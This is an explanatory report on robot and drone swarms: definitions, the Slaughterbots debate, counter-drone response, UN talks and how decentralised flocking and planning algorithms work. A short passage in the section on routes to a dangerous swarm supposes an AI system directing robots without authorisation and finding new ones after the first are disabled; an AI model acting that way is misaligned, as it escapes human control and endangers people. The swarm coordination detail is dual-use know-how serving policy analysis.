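# Robot and Drone Swarms as an AI-Enabled Emergency: What They Can Do, and How a Government Could Detect and Stop Them

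## What a robot swarm is, and how it differs from many drones

A robot swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another to carry out a task, with little or no human steering of individual machines. The idea comes from ants, fish and birds, which produce complicated group behaviour by responding in simple ways to their neighbours. Engineers have spent about two decades building robots that do something similar. Armed forces want swarms for reconnaissance and attack, and rescue services want them for searching. Some policy analysts also count swarms among the dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) that could unfold faster than a government can react. Whether they are right depends on what swarms can already do, and on whether anyone could detect a hostile one and stop it in time. Both questions are hard to discuss because people use the word "swarm" for everything from drone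 light shows to weapons.

In this report, a swarm is three or more robots that adjust their actions to one another to pursue a shared task. This definition combines two sources. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office, which advises the US Congress, describes swarm technology as coordinating at least three and up to thousands of drones, which perform missions cooperatively with limited need for human attention. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses a working definition with no minimum number, based on robots that "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". The minimum of three is a convention, and the UN study found no agreed definition, noting that some experts set the minimum at two machines and others at 40.

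The requirement that drones "adjust" excludes most of the famous drone light shows. In October 2025, 15,947 drones drew towers and blossoms in the sky over the Chinese city of Liuyang, and according to TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record*, each followed a programmed flight path. If one drone in such a show drops out, its neighbours fly on as planned, leaving a hole in the picture. GAO counts light displays as a simple use of swarm technology, so its definition is broader than the one above. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that such displays are "true" swarming. Their example is Intel's show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which an external computer commanded all 1,218 drones and the drones made no decisions themselves.

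A mass raid, in which an attacker sends many drones at once, each with its own pilot or program, is also not a swarm, because the drones do not coordinate. Russia's Defence Ministry said that its forces shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones on the night of 15 to 16 November 2026, though ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) cautions that nobody can independently verify the figure. The previous record was 1,254 on 29 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*. Neither report mentions any coordination among the drones. Journalists often call Russia's launches "swarms" as well, and ASIS's *Drone Swarms*, an article for security professionals, objects to the word because the drones do not coordinate.

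Coordination matters to a defender because it changes what happens after the first losses. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, that in a real swarm another drone might replace a lost one. The swarm might also send some drones ahead to draw fire from air defences so that the rest can go through the gap. Drones in a mass raid cannot adapt like that, but they can still do a great deal of harm through numbers alone, because any defence is saturated when attackers arrive faster than it can deal with them. On that November night, according to the mayor's account in ABC News, about 600 drones flew towards Moscow and 191 got close enough to be shot down on the approach to the city. Fires broke out at four industrial sites in the Azov area.

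From the ground, a swarm can look like a large group of robots that merely fly at the same time. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the algorithms, and someone watching a radar screen does not know them.

The definition also covers robots that don't fly. A glossary that Brookings (2024) published, written by American experts in an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts, defines a drone as a land, sea or air vehicle under remote or automatic control. Researchers have built a swarm of swimming robots inspired by fish, and in 2014 a Harvard team had 1,000 small ground robots assemble themselves into shapes. Roborder, a European Union border surveillance project, combines aircraft with ground vehicles, boats and underwater craft. Humanoid robots, the walking machines now entering factories, would also qualify if three or more of them coordinated.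 Most counter-drone systems, meaning equipment that detects, tracks, identifies or stops drones, look for aircraft, and a radar pointed at the sky can't detect machines that are already inside a building.

Civil uses of swarms draw on the same technology as military ones. GAO lists finding missing people, tracking wildfires and planting seeds. Carnegie Mellon University's *When One Drone Isn't Enough* describes one team there that wants drones to map a cave or a collapsed building together, and another that is training drones to read the heart rate of wounded people from slight changes in facial colour. The second project is part of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and is meant for battlefields as well as disasters. Radio does not reach far into a cave, so robots there have to work without an operator, and a robot that can do so is also useful where an enemy is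 jamming the radio.

### Number, coordination and human control

The number of machines in a group, how they coordinate, and the role a person plays vary independently. Inferring one from another causes much confusion.

The number of drones is the easiest feature to measure. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* gives 33,615, in the Chinese province of Sichuan on 20 May 2026. Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, has been used with far fewer. The Cipher Brief, citing a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, wrote that army units had used it in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. These small groups are much closer to what a defender should worry about than the record flight is. Guinness credits the record to "distributed control" but does not explain what, if anything, the drones worked out for themselves.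 There is reason to be cautious about that claim, because DroneXL (2026) reported that a single computer ran all 22,580 drones in a show by the company EHang over Hefei in February 2026.

Coordination ranges from none, as in a mass raid, through central control to decentralised control. Under central control, one computer or lead robot gathers information and issues orders. In warehouses, for example, a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots. Under decentralised control, each robot chooses its own actions using its sensors and data from nearby robots. Harvard's 1,000 robots are the standard example, because planning centrally for that many would take too much computation.

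A fleet can change between central control and swarming while it operates. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose fleets that start under a central planner and switch to local rules when central control becomes too demanding. In their warehouse example, a blockage in one area makes it too slow to calculate a safe path for every robot. The robots nearby then head for their own goals while avoiding one another. The planner still controls the rest of the building, and the affected robots return to it once the blockage clears. The threshold for returning to central control differs from the threshold for leaving it, so that a fleet near the boundary does not keep switching back and forth. A defender's classification of a fleet as centrally controlled or as a swarm may therefore be right at launch but wrong a few minutes later.

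Many academics reserve the word "swarm" for large, decentralised groups of robots. Using this strict definition, Kegeleirs and Birattari wrote in *Towards applied swarm robotics* (June 2025) that nobody had yet reported a commercial or industrial deployment. They blame cheap laboratory robots with poor sensors, and the strictness of the definition, which discourages useful hybrids. Experts who say swarms are already used in war and experts who say they have barely left the laboratory may therefore differ only in how they define the word.

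Human control ranges from a person piloting every machine to an autonomous weapon, which Brookings, following Pentagon policy, defines as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Ukraine's "Spider Web" operation of June 2025, which sent more than 100 drones against Russian air bases, still relied heavily on human direction, according to The Cipher Brief. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator falls between these extremes. It is Pentagon software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains, such as air and sea. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department announced progress on it in November 2026.

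People can still make the most important decisions in a tightly coordinated swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm with decentralised control in which a person chooses the target and authorises the attack, and the robots decide among themselves which of them will carry it out, based on distance and payload. A single drone that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon, but it is not a swarm because it has no other drones to coordinate with.

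### Incidents and hazards

Governments that want to track such systems need to separate harm that has happened from harm that might. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these. An incident does not require the AI system to fail, so the définition includes injuries caused by an AI-enabled weapon working exactly as its makers intended. It excludes a mass raid by drones with no AI on board, regardless of how many people are hurt.

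The OECD also runs a public monitor of incidents and hazards, which tends to list military swarm programmes as hazards. Its entry *US-China AI Drone Swarm Arms Race Raises Global Security Risks* (April 2024) covers weapons under development and notes no reported harm. Its other entries include *Red Cat Expands AI-Driven Swarm Robotics for Defense Through Acquisitions and Partnerships* (March 2026), which covers an American drone maker's purchase of a swarm software firm, and *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Swarm Drones for Military Use* (May 2026), which covers systems that Ukrainian companies presented at a conference in Lviv.

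These labels deserve limited weight because software assigns them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, one language model discards what seems irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the summary from three of the articles. The OECD says it does not independently verify the information. The Ukrainian entry, for example, states that there are no reported incidents so far, although the press had described more than 100 combat uses of Swarmer's software the year before. The models had only the articles about the conference. A count of hazards in the monitor therefore reflects press coverage more than danger.

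### Detect, identify, decide, stop

To respond to a hostile group of robots, defenders must detect the machines, identify them, decide what to do and then stop them.

Detection means noticing that something is there, by radar, radio receiver, camera or microphone. Identification means establishing what the object is and whether it is a threat, and it can fail even when detection works. On 26 November 2019, a slow-moving blob on radar put the White House into lockdown. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that it may have been a flock of birds, though nobody confirmed that. Attribution means finding out who sent a drone, and it may come long after the drone has gone.

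The decision to shoot down a drone is a legal and organisational matter more than a technical one. In March 2025 the United States held a war game about drone attacks on its military sites, with more than 100 participants from 30 agencies. The Cipher Brief reports that one of the main worries to emerge was the lack of clear rules of engagement across nearly 500 installations. A guard who sees a drone and knows it is hostile may still not know whether anyone is allowed to shoot it down.

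GAO's *Counter-Drone Technologies* (2022) lists jamming, capturing and disabling as ways to stop drones. Each gets harder as the number of drones rises, and jamming an operator's signal is less effective against robots under decentralised control, which can keep operating without that signal.

All four steps must fit into the same few minutes. Wennie Tabib, who develops the cave-mapping drones at Carnegie Mellon University, says that drones can fly at 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a drone first noticed 10 kilometres away arrives in six minutes. If identifying it takes four minutes, two minutes remain to decide on a response and carry it out.

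### Three routes to a dangerous swarm

The most obvious route is for a state or an armed group to build a swarm. Samuel Bendett, a military drone analyst quoted by ASIS, says the United States, Israel, China, Russia, Turkey and Iran are working towards swarms, and India and South Korea may be too. Armed groups and criminals are further behind on coordination, but they have already used many drones at once. ASIS describes a case in which criminals disrupted an FBI hostage rescue team with dozens of drones, probably flown by several people.

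Someone could instead take over robots that are already in use. GAO warns that attackers might hijack drones. If many machines share a software flaw, a single intruder may be able to control them all in a fleet takeover. The intruder doesn't have to build robots or smuggle them in, because customers have already bought them and put them in homes, warehouses and streets. An intruder who can only send every robot the same command has something closer to a mass raid than a swarm, and would still have to supply the coordination.

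The remaining possibility is that an AI system directs robots without authorisation. This would be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Some of the technical parts exist. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes software in which a language model turns a plain-language command into a behaviour tree, a structured plan of conditions and actions for a group of robots. A second program checks that the plan is well formed before accepting it. In that system the command comes from a person, but the check would not detect a plan that nobody had requested.

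The first sign may be the same on all three routes, with machines moving where they should not be, but the way to stop them differs. Against a purpose-built swarm, a government has little besides its counter-drone systems. If a fleet has been hijacked, the manufacturer may be able to disconnect the robots or repair the flaw, provided someone realizes quickly enough that a flaw is the cause. If an AI system is giving the orders, it could find other robots after the first ones are disabled, so the government may need to shut down a computer far from any of them.

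## The warning that cheap armed drones could kill on a large scale

The best-known warning about purpose-built swarms is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that premiered in November 2017 at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. In the film, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face, evades capture and kills with an explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came up with the idea, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, paid for the production. The drone was entirely computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador at the meeting, by contrast, told Russell that such weapons could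 not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

### From available parts to mass killing

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell argues that the components already exist. By 2015, quadcopters could be a few centimetres across, software for self-driving cars could track people in video, and game-playing programs could make tactical decisions. Armed forces already had weapons light enough for drones. He thinks a weapon is in many ways easier to design than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, whereas an army will accept a weapon that works 80% of the time and can send three if one might fail. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he guessed that a wartime crash programme could miniaturise and mass-produce such a weapon in less than two years.

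Russell's next premise is that each drone would be cheap, because he expects mass production to bring the price very low. The arms dealer in the film gives a fictional figure, claiming that $25 million worth of drones could wipe out half a city, a line that the military analyst Zachary Kallenborn recalls in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

The premise that one person can launch many drones depends on autonomy. Russell told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were still better at the job. There are not enough pilots for tens of thousands of drones, so the drones have to find their own targets. He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the work. An attacker can then do more harm by adding hardware without adding people.

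If all of this is right, the harm a group can do depends on how much money it has rather than how many members. Investigators would have fewer chances to hear about a plot, because fewer people would need to take part. The argument doesn't require the drones to coordinate, though. It would hold even if each drone in a mass raid found and attacked its target independently.

### Scharre's objections and the reply

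Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, answered the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The opening of his article, which appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calls the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four other assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018): that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. He rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

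Scharre noted that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and said that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He later told Breaking Defense (2019) that a bigger threat gives people more incentive to invest in countermeasures. He thought that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already everywhere, but he doubted that they could make thousands of them.

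Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long extracts. Their best argument is that the Switchblade, a small American attack drone, was already in mass production for use against soldiers, and a buyer could easily turn it on civilians. If so, the means for mass killing can come into existence without any government intending mass killing. They also expected autonomous micro-drones to become cheaper than AK-47 rifles, and estimated that the 2015 budget of the armed group ISIS, about $2 billion, would buy millions of them on a black market.

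Their answer on defences is weaker. They cited the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941, when countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective after nine months, even though Britain had every reason to improve them. The example is a fair warning against assuming that a defence will arrive in time, but it covers only nine months, and governments have now been working on drone defences for well over a decade.

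In a rejoinder that CNAS (2018) posted in part, Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions react to technology. In his closing piece, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that armed groups would launch larger attacks with more autonomous drones and eventually with swarms. He still thought the attacks were unlikely to reach a scale that deserved the words "mass destruction".

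### Which premises have held up since 2022

The claim about cost has held up best. Choussat (2026), who restates the warning for the newsletter AI Frontiers, puts the price of the explosive-carrying drones used in Ukraine at $500 and attributes 80% of casualties in that war to drone strikes. At that price, $2 billion would buy four million drones, so the reply's "millions" was reasonable arithmetic, though it assumes that someone has that many to sell. The $500 drones also need human pilots. Drones that can explore the inside of a building on their own typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Choussat forecasts that a disposable version will cost thousands.

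Events have also mostly confirmed that the components exist. A module for terminal guidance, which steers a drone to its target after the pilot loses the connection, costs another $500 or so. People are still better than machines at telling a camouflaged ally from an enemy, which Choussat gives as the main reason armies keep pilots. An attacker who does not care whom he kills does not need that skill, so judging by the war may lead us to underestimate what someone could do with the same parts against civilians.

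The premise that one person can launch thousands of drones that choose their own victims remains unconfirmed. Most small attack drones in Ukraine still have their own pilot, and the coordinated groups reported there have had three to eight drones. Long-range drones that fly to fixed coordinates need no pilot, which helps explain how a country can send more than a thousand in one night, but they do not search for people. Large-scale harm still depends on factories, launch crews and trained operators as well as money.

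Scharre's argument has also held up only in part. Defences did adapt, and Choussat writes that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, so Russell's 2017 statement that he knew of no effective countermeasures is out of date. But the drones that get through have done enormous damage, and countermeasures have proved less reassuring than Scharre implied. Later trials of weapons against many drones at once give more direct evidence.

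There is no public record of terrorists attempting anything on the scale of the film. Scharre's example from 2018 was an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. Ukraine's "Spider Web" operation was much larger. Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, and showed that an attacker can hide a large launch inside the target country. But a state security service ran the operation, and its targets were parked bombers. Governments have mass-produced small armed drones, as Russell expected, but for use on battlefields. Choussat agrees that most countries have little reason to build indiscriminate ones, but worries about weaker states that want a cheap deterrent.

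### Would such a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

Russell has called these drones weapons of mass destruction since at least 2017. Kallenborn (2020) tested the claim in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre. He concluded that it is true only of armed, fully autonomous swarms, whose drones both move and select targets without human control.

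"Weapon of mass destruction" has no settled definition. Kallenborn cites a count of 20 different definitions within the US government alone. A 1946 UN definition covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon comparable "in destructive effect". Kallenborn objects that this is too broad, because chemical and biological weapons include poisons that assassins use on one person, so a handgun would be comparable. He instead asks why governments treat these weapons separately, and finds three reasons.

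One reason is the amount of harm. Kallenborn argues that a swarm can exceed any threshold because its owner can add drones, and that the main limit is software able to coordinate so many. Another reason is moral. Gas and fallout drift beyond their targets, and he thinks autonomous drones would be similarly indiscriminate because they cannot reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a soldier from a farmer with a gun. The last reason is that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons injure people by unusual means, which call for special defences such as vaccines and protective suits. He concedes that this reason does not apply to swarms, since drones carry ordinary weapons.

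That concession is a good reason to reject the label. A ministry that prepares for nerve gas needs detectors and antidotes, and neither helps against a drone with a bomb. Scale is also open to dispute, because almost any conventional weapon causes mass casualties if an army uses enough of it, and Kallenborn accepts that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. His later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, keeps the label but adds that swarms need a strong industrial base and are vulnerable to attacks on the information they share.

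Other critics want to drop the term "WMD" altogether, because it groups weapons that differ greatly in destructiveness and because politicians can exploit it. Kallenborn opens *In Defense of 'WMD'* with the most damaging example, the case for invading Iraq in 2003. He answers the charge of exploitation with a 2012 Washington Post poll about Syria, in which support for US military involvement was 17% in general and 63% if Syria used chemical weapons against its people. The words "chemical weapons" produced that difference, so abolishing the term "WMD" would not prevent it.

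Russell and Kallenborn apply the same label for nearly opposite reasons. Kallenborn argues on moral grounds that the drones would be unable to discriminate between targets. Russell fears that they would discriminate very well, and could kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city or every member of an ethnic group. He considers the long debate about targeting errors a distraction. Better image recognition would weaken Kallenborn's argument and strengthen Russell's.

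Labeling these swarms weapons of mass destruction would bring them under existing treaties that forbid placing such weapons on the seabed or in orbit, because the treaties don't define the term. The label would do little to help a government stop an attack on a city.

### Three meanings of "fast-moving"

People who call swarms a fast-moving danger may mean that an attack is short, that the technology spreads quickly, or that new software can change a machine's abilities overnight. Each claim requires different evidence and a different response.

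Flight times support the claim that an attack is short. A small drone with an explosive payload usually has about 15 minutes of power, according to Choussat, and one that takes off inside a city may need far less. No cabinet can meet in that time, so whoever responds must already have the equipment and the authority. The emergency might last much longer, though. Choussat imagines drones keeping a city under siege for weeks, which is speculation but would give ministers time to make decisions. Preparing an attack is also slow because someone has to buy, store and transport the drones, and that may be the best opportunity to detect them.

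Drones have spread very fast, and swarms more slowly. ISIS carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, and by 2020 researchers at Bard College had counted 95 countries with military drones. Choussat adds that the parts are ordinary consumer goods, which sanctions have failed to keep out of Russia. In 2020 Kallenborn found no armed group that had developed a swarm and no commercial software for drones that communicate with one another. This could change abruptly, because anyone who has written the coordination algorithms can easily share them, as Kallenborn points out in another article, and it is much harder to stop the spread of a file than a shipment of aircraft.

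The claim about overnight change has the least support. It is plausible in principle, since an inspector could examine a fleet without learning whether it can choose its own targets, and Kallenborn's Modern War Institute essay says full autonomy "exists primarily in code". But new code can make a machine autonomous only if it already has suitable cameras and computing power. The terminal guidance modules in Ukraine are extra hardware, so they are poor evidence for change by software alone. Kallenborn also notes that a dependable military swarm takes serious design and testing. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre described armed forces automating one task after another, much as carmakers have done on the way to self-driving cars. Sudden change is a more plausible danger in fleets of identical robots that already receive updates over the internet.

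### The United Nations talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology.

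The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had led the push for a binding protocol, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

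These talks have produced no agreed rule on swarms, and the mandate, as Jurist describes it, does not single them out. The UN's definition of an autonomous weapon, like the Pentagon's, depends on whether a person selects the target, not on how many drones are used. It would cover a swarm whose drones choose their own targets but not one that attacks a target someone has picked.

A 2019 proposal addresses the danger in the film more directly. Russell and a small group that included opponents of a ban considered prohibiting only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. The limit would prohibit small anti-personnel drones that someone could launch by the thousand, but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell considers it second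 best because it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and because he expects manufacturers to push against the limit and a black market to appear.

Even a complete ban would not stop a group from building a few dozen drones, and Russell does not claim that it would. He models his proposal on the ban on chemical weapons, whose recipes are easy to find but which nobody mass-produces. The chemical weapons ban requires chemical companies to check who their customers are and report large orders. Drone makers could do the same, although an order for 10,000 drones is less suspicious now that light shows use more than that. In 2017 Russell thought a ban within a decade was less likely than not. The experts' mandate runs to the end of 2028, a year after that decade ends.

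## Ten drones in a bamboo forest and how robots coordinate without a central controller

Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer at the company Symbolics, wanted to animate a flock of birds without plotting each bird's path by hand and redoing every path whenever the flock's course changed. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), he gave every simulated bird the same three rules: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, try to match their speed and heading, and try to stay close to them. Engineers now usually call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion, the names used in Lawlor's lecture notes, *Boids*. The birds had no leader and no plan of the flock, but many people who saw the animation immediately recognised it as a flock.

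### One step with three robots

Suppose that robots A, B and C are moving on flat ground and that each can see the other two. The pair (8, 6) means 8 metres east and 6 metres north, and velocities use the same two directions in metres per second. A and B are travelling east, only 2 metres apart, while C is some way off and travelling north. The rules need strengths, and these keep the arithmetic easy:

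- Separation: for each neighbour closer than 3 metres, add 0.5 m/s directly away from it.
- Alignment: add half the difference between the neighbours' average velocity and the robot's own.
- Cohesion: for every metre between the robot and its neighbours' average position, add 0.1 m/s in that direction.

Robot B is 2 metres north of robot A, so separation pushes A south, adding (0, −0.5) to its velocity. A's neighbours have an average velocity of (1, 1) and A's own is (2, 0), so alignment adds (−0.5, 0.5). The neighbours' average position is (4, 4), so cohesion adds (0.4, 0.4). The total is (−0.1, 0.4), which changes A's velocity from (2, 0) to (1.9, 0.4). The same calculation for B and C gives the rest of the table.

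| Robot | Position | Velocity | Separation | Alignment | Cohesion | New velocity | Position 1 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | (1.9, 0.4) | (1.9, 0.4) |
| B | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1) | (1.9, 1.1) | (1.9, 3.1) |
| C | (8, 6) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (−0.8, −0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) | (8.2, 6.5) |

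After one second, A and B have moved from 2 metres apart to 2.7, and B and C from 8.9 metres apart to 7.2. The headings of A and C, which differed by 90 degrees, now differ by 56. Over further steps the three come together, with their spacing varying around 3 metres, and travel a little north of east. That direction comes from averaging their three starting velocities; none of them started out in it, and nobody chose it.

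Adding the three results together, as in this example, worked "pretty well" for Reynolds until a bird approached a wall. If one rule steered it left and another steered it right, the two cancelled out and the bird flew straight on. He therefore ranked collision avoidance first and postponed the lower-ranked rules in an emergency. He also found that the birds needed a limited view. In an early version, each bird was drawn to the centre of the whole flock, so scattered birds all rushed to the same point at once.

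A person could still direct the flock. Reynolds added a rule that drew each bird towards a target, so he could lead the flock by moving the target, without steering any individual bird.

### The flight through the forest

Reynolds's software gave his birds the exact position and velocity of everything around them. A real drone has to estimate these from its own sensors, and the estimates are always slightly wrong. In May 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University reported in *Science Robotics* that they had flown a group of palm-sized drones, ten according to ScienceAlert and DroneXL (2022), through a bamboo forest in China. Each drone carried stereo cameras and a computer, and found its own way between the stems while exchanging data with the others.

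The Zhejiang group had set out its planning method a year earlier. *Decentralized Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning for Multicopter Swarms* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each drone first estimates its position. It tracks how its camera image shifts as it moves and combines this with readings of its own acceleration and rotation. Small errors add up, so the drones' position estimates gradually drift apart. When one drone sees another, it corrects the drift using the gap between where the neighbour appears and where it should be.

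The drone also builds a map of nearby obstacles from its depth camera, first deleting any pixels that show other drones because these would interfere with the map. Meanwhile, it receives its neighbours' planned paths by radio. The radio network also keeps the drones' clocks in step, and it is the only link between them. Each drone treats the paths it has received as fixed and plans around them, without negotiating.

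The last step is to choose a path. The drone's computer looks for the one with the lowest total cost, where

total cost = w₁ × effort + w₂ × time + w₃ × excess speed or acceleration + w₄ × closeness to obstacles + w₅ × closeness to other drones + w₆ × uneven checkpoints

and each w is a weight that the engineers set. Low effort means a smooth path. The closeness terms are zero as long as the drone keeps a safe clearance, and then rise steeply. For other drones, the penalty at each moment depends on the cube of C² − d², where C is the required clearance and d is the predicted distance. If C is 1 metre, a predicted distance of 0.8 metres gives a penalty of about 0.05, and 0.5 metres gives about 0.42, nine times as much. The planner counts vertical distance as less than it really is, because a drone flying just below another gets caught in the downwash from its rotors.

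The planner tests for collisions at checkpoints along each path. If the checkpoints bunch up, the planner can miss a thin obstacle, such as a bamboo stem, that lies between two of them. The planner can change a path's timing as well as its shape, so if two drones approach the same gap, one can slow down. A planner that could only change the shape would send that drone on a detour to use up time.

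All this is quick to compute. In simulations with eight drones and 100 obstacles, a desktop processor found a path in less than a thousandth of a second. A related system for flying in formation, described in *Distributed Swarm Trajectory Optimization for Formation Flight in Dense Environments* (2021), replans every second and checks for collisions 100 times a second.

The flights were slow. In the 2021 tests, three real drones flew indoors with a speed limit of 3 metres per second in empty space and 2 among obstacles, where the narrowest gap was under a metre. In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) put the average speed of the planner's original real-world flights at about 2 metres per second, a slow jog. They also tested the forest planner in a simulator, where it did fairly well below 3 metres per second but failed much more often as the target speed rose. They blame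 the delay that builds up when a drone maps, plans and steers in sequence. They were promoting a rival method, but their explanation is plausible and consistent with the Zhejiang group's own speed limits.

The forest flight showed that small drones can carry enough sensors and computing power to fly through clutter together. It provides little evidence about whether they could search for something or choose a target, because people had told them where to go.

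### Why a large number is not evidence of autonomy

In 2014 a Harvard team ran a swarm of 1,024 ground robots called Kilobots, about a hundred times as many robots as in the forest drone swarm. Each Kilobot was about 3 centimetres wide and used vibrating motors to shuffle across a table. The robots signalled to one another by bouncing infrared light off the table's surface, over distances of up to about 10 centimetres. A Kilobot could tell how far away a neighbour was, but not in which direction.

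Every Kilobot had the same program and a picture of the shape to build. The researchers placed four robots beside the crowd to mark where the shape should start. Robots on the outside of the crowd crawled around its edge until they reached these four. A robot could then calculate its coordinates from its distances to at least three robots that already knew theirs. It kept moving along the edge of the growing shape until it found a place inside the picture, then stopped and became a reference point for the next robot.

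With so many cheap robots, some were bound to get stuck or be pushed out of place, and one stuck robot could block all those behind it. A Kilobot could not detect such a fault alone, but it could do so by checking whether its distances to its neighbours were changing as they should. A shape took about 12 hours to complete, according to Scientific American's *1,000-Robot Swarm Created by Researchers*. In the same article, Mark Yim, a robotics engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, says that earlier demonstrations had involved roughly 50 robots.

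The Kilobots were thoroughly decentralised, but they could do only one kind of task, on a table. Drone shows like the one over Liuyang use far more robots but need almost no autonomy, because their designers script every drone's path. Reynolds wanted to avoid scripting each bird in 1987 because it was too tedious for an animator, but software now makes this easy by writing the paths.

Ten drones in a forest are therefore better evidence of autonomy than 20,000 above a stadium. An observer can infer something about an operator's money and launch arrangements from a swarm's size, but to judge autonomy they would have to see how the group responds when something upsets the plan, such as an unmapped tree or a missing neighbour. The forest drones had to deal with unmapped trees constantly. Even outdoors without trees, decentralised flocks have been fairly small. One group of researchers flew a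 self-organised flock of 30 drones, the largest of its kind when they reported it, and those drones relied on satellite positioning and radio.

### Learned flight and coordination without radio

More recent work replaces much of the forest drones' mapping and planning with a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into steering commands. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs in a simulator built from simple equations of motion. Because the equations are differentiable, the training program can calculate how each small change in steering would have altered the result, so it needs far fewer trials than ordinary trial and error. They scored the network on keeping to the desired velocity, avoiding obstacles and flying smoothly. They did not reward cooperation, and they represented other drones in training simply as moving spheres.

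The researchers then put three real drones on each side of a gate too small for all six to pass at once, and had the two groups swap sides. The drones had no radio contact with one another and nobody had programmed them to take turns, but all six got through. Some waited, some followed others and some backed off to let others pass. In a separate test, one drone flew through a forest at 20 metres per second, ten times the speed of the Zhejiang flights. Its onboard computer cost $21. The work appeared in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence as *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (2025).

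In the gate experiment, however, a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with fixed cameras around a room, gave each drone its speed and the direction of its goal. The drones coordinated without radio, but in an unfamiliar building they would have needed another way to determine where they were going.

*Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm that uses neither radio nor outside positioning. One drone, the leader, knows the route. The followers don't know the destination or which drone is the leader. Each follower carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and recognises other drones by the reflective tape on them. A neural network trained by trial and error in simulation keeps each follower near its neighbours and away from obstacles, so the group ends up following the leader.

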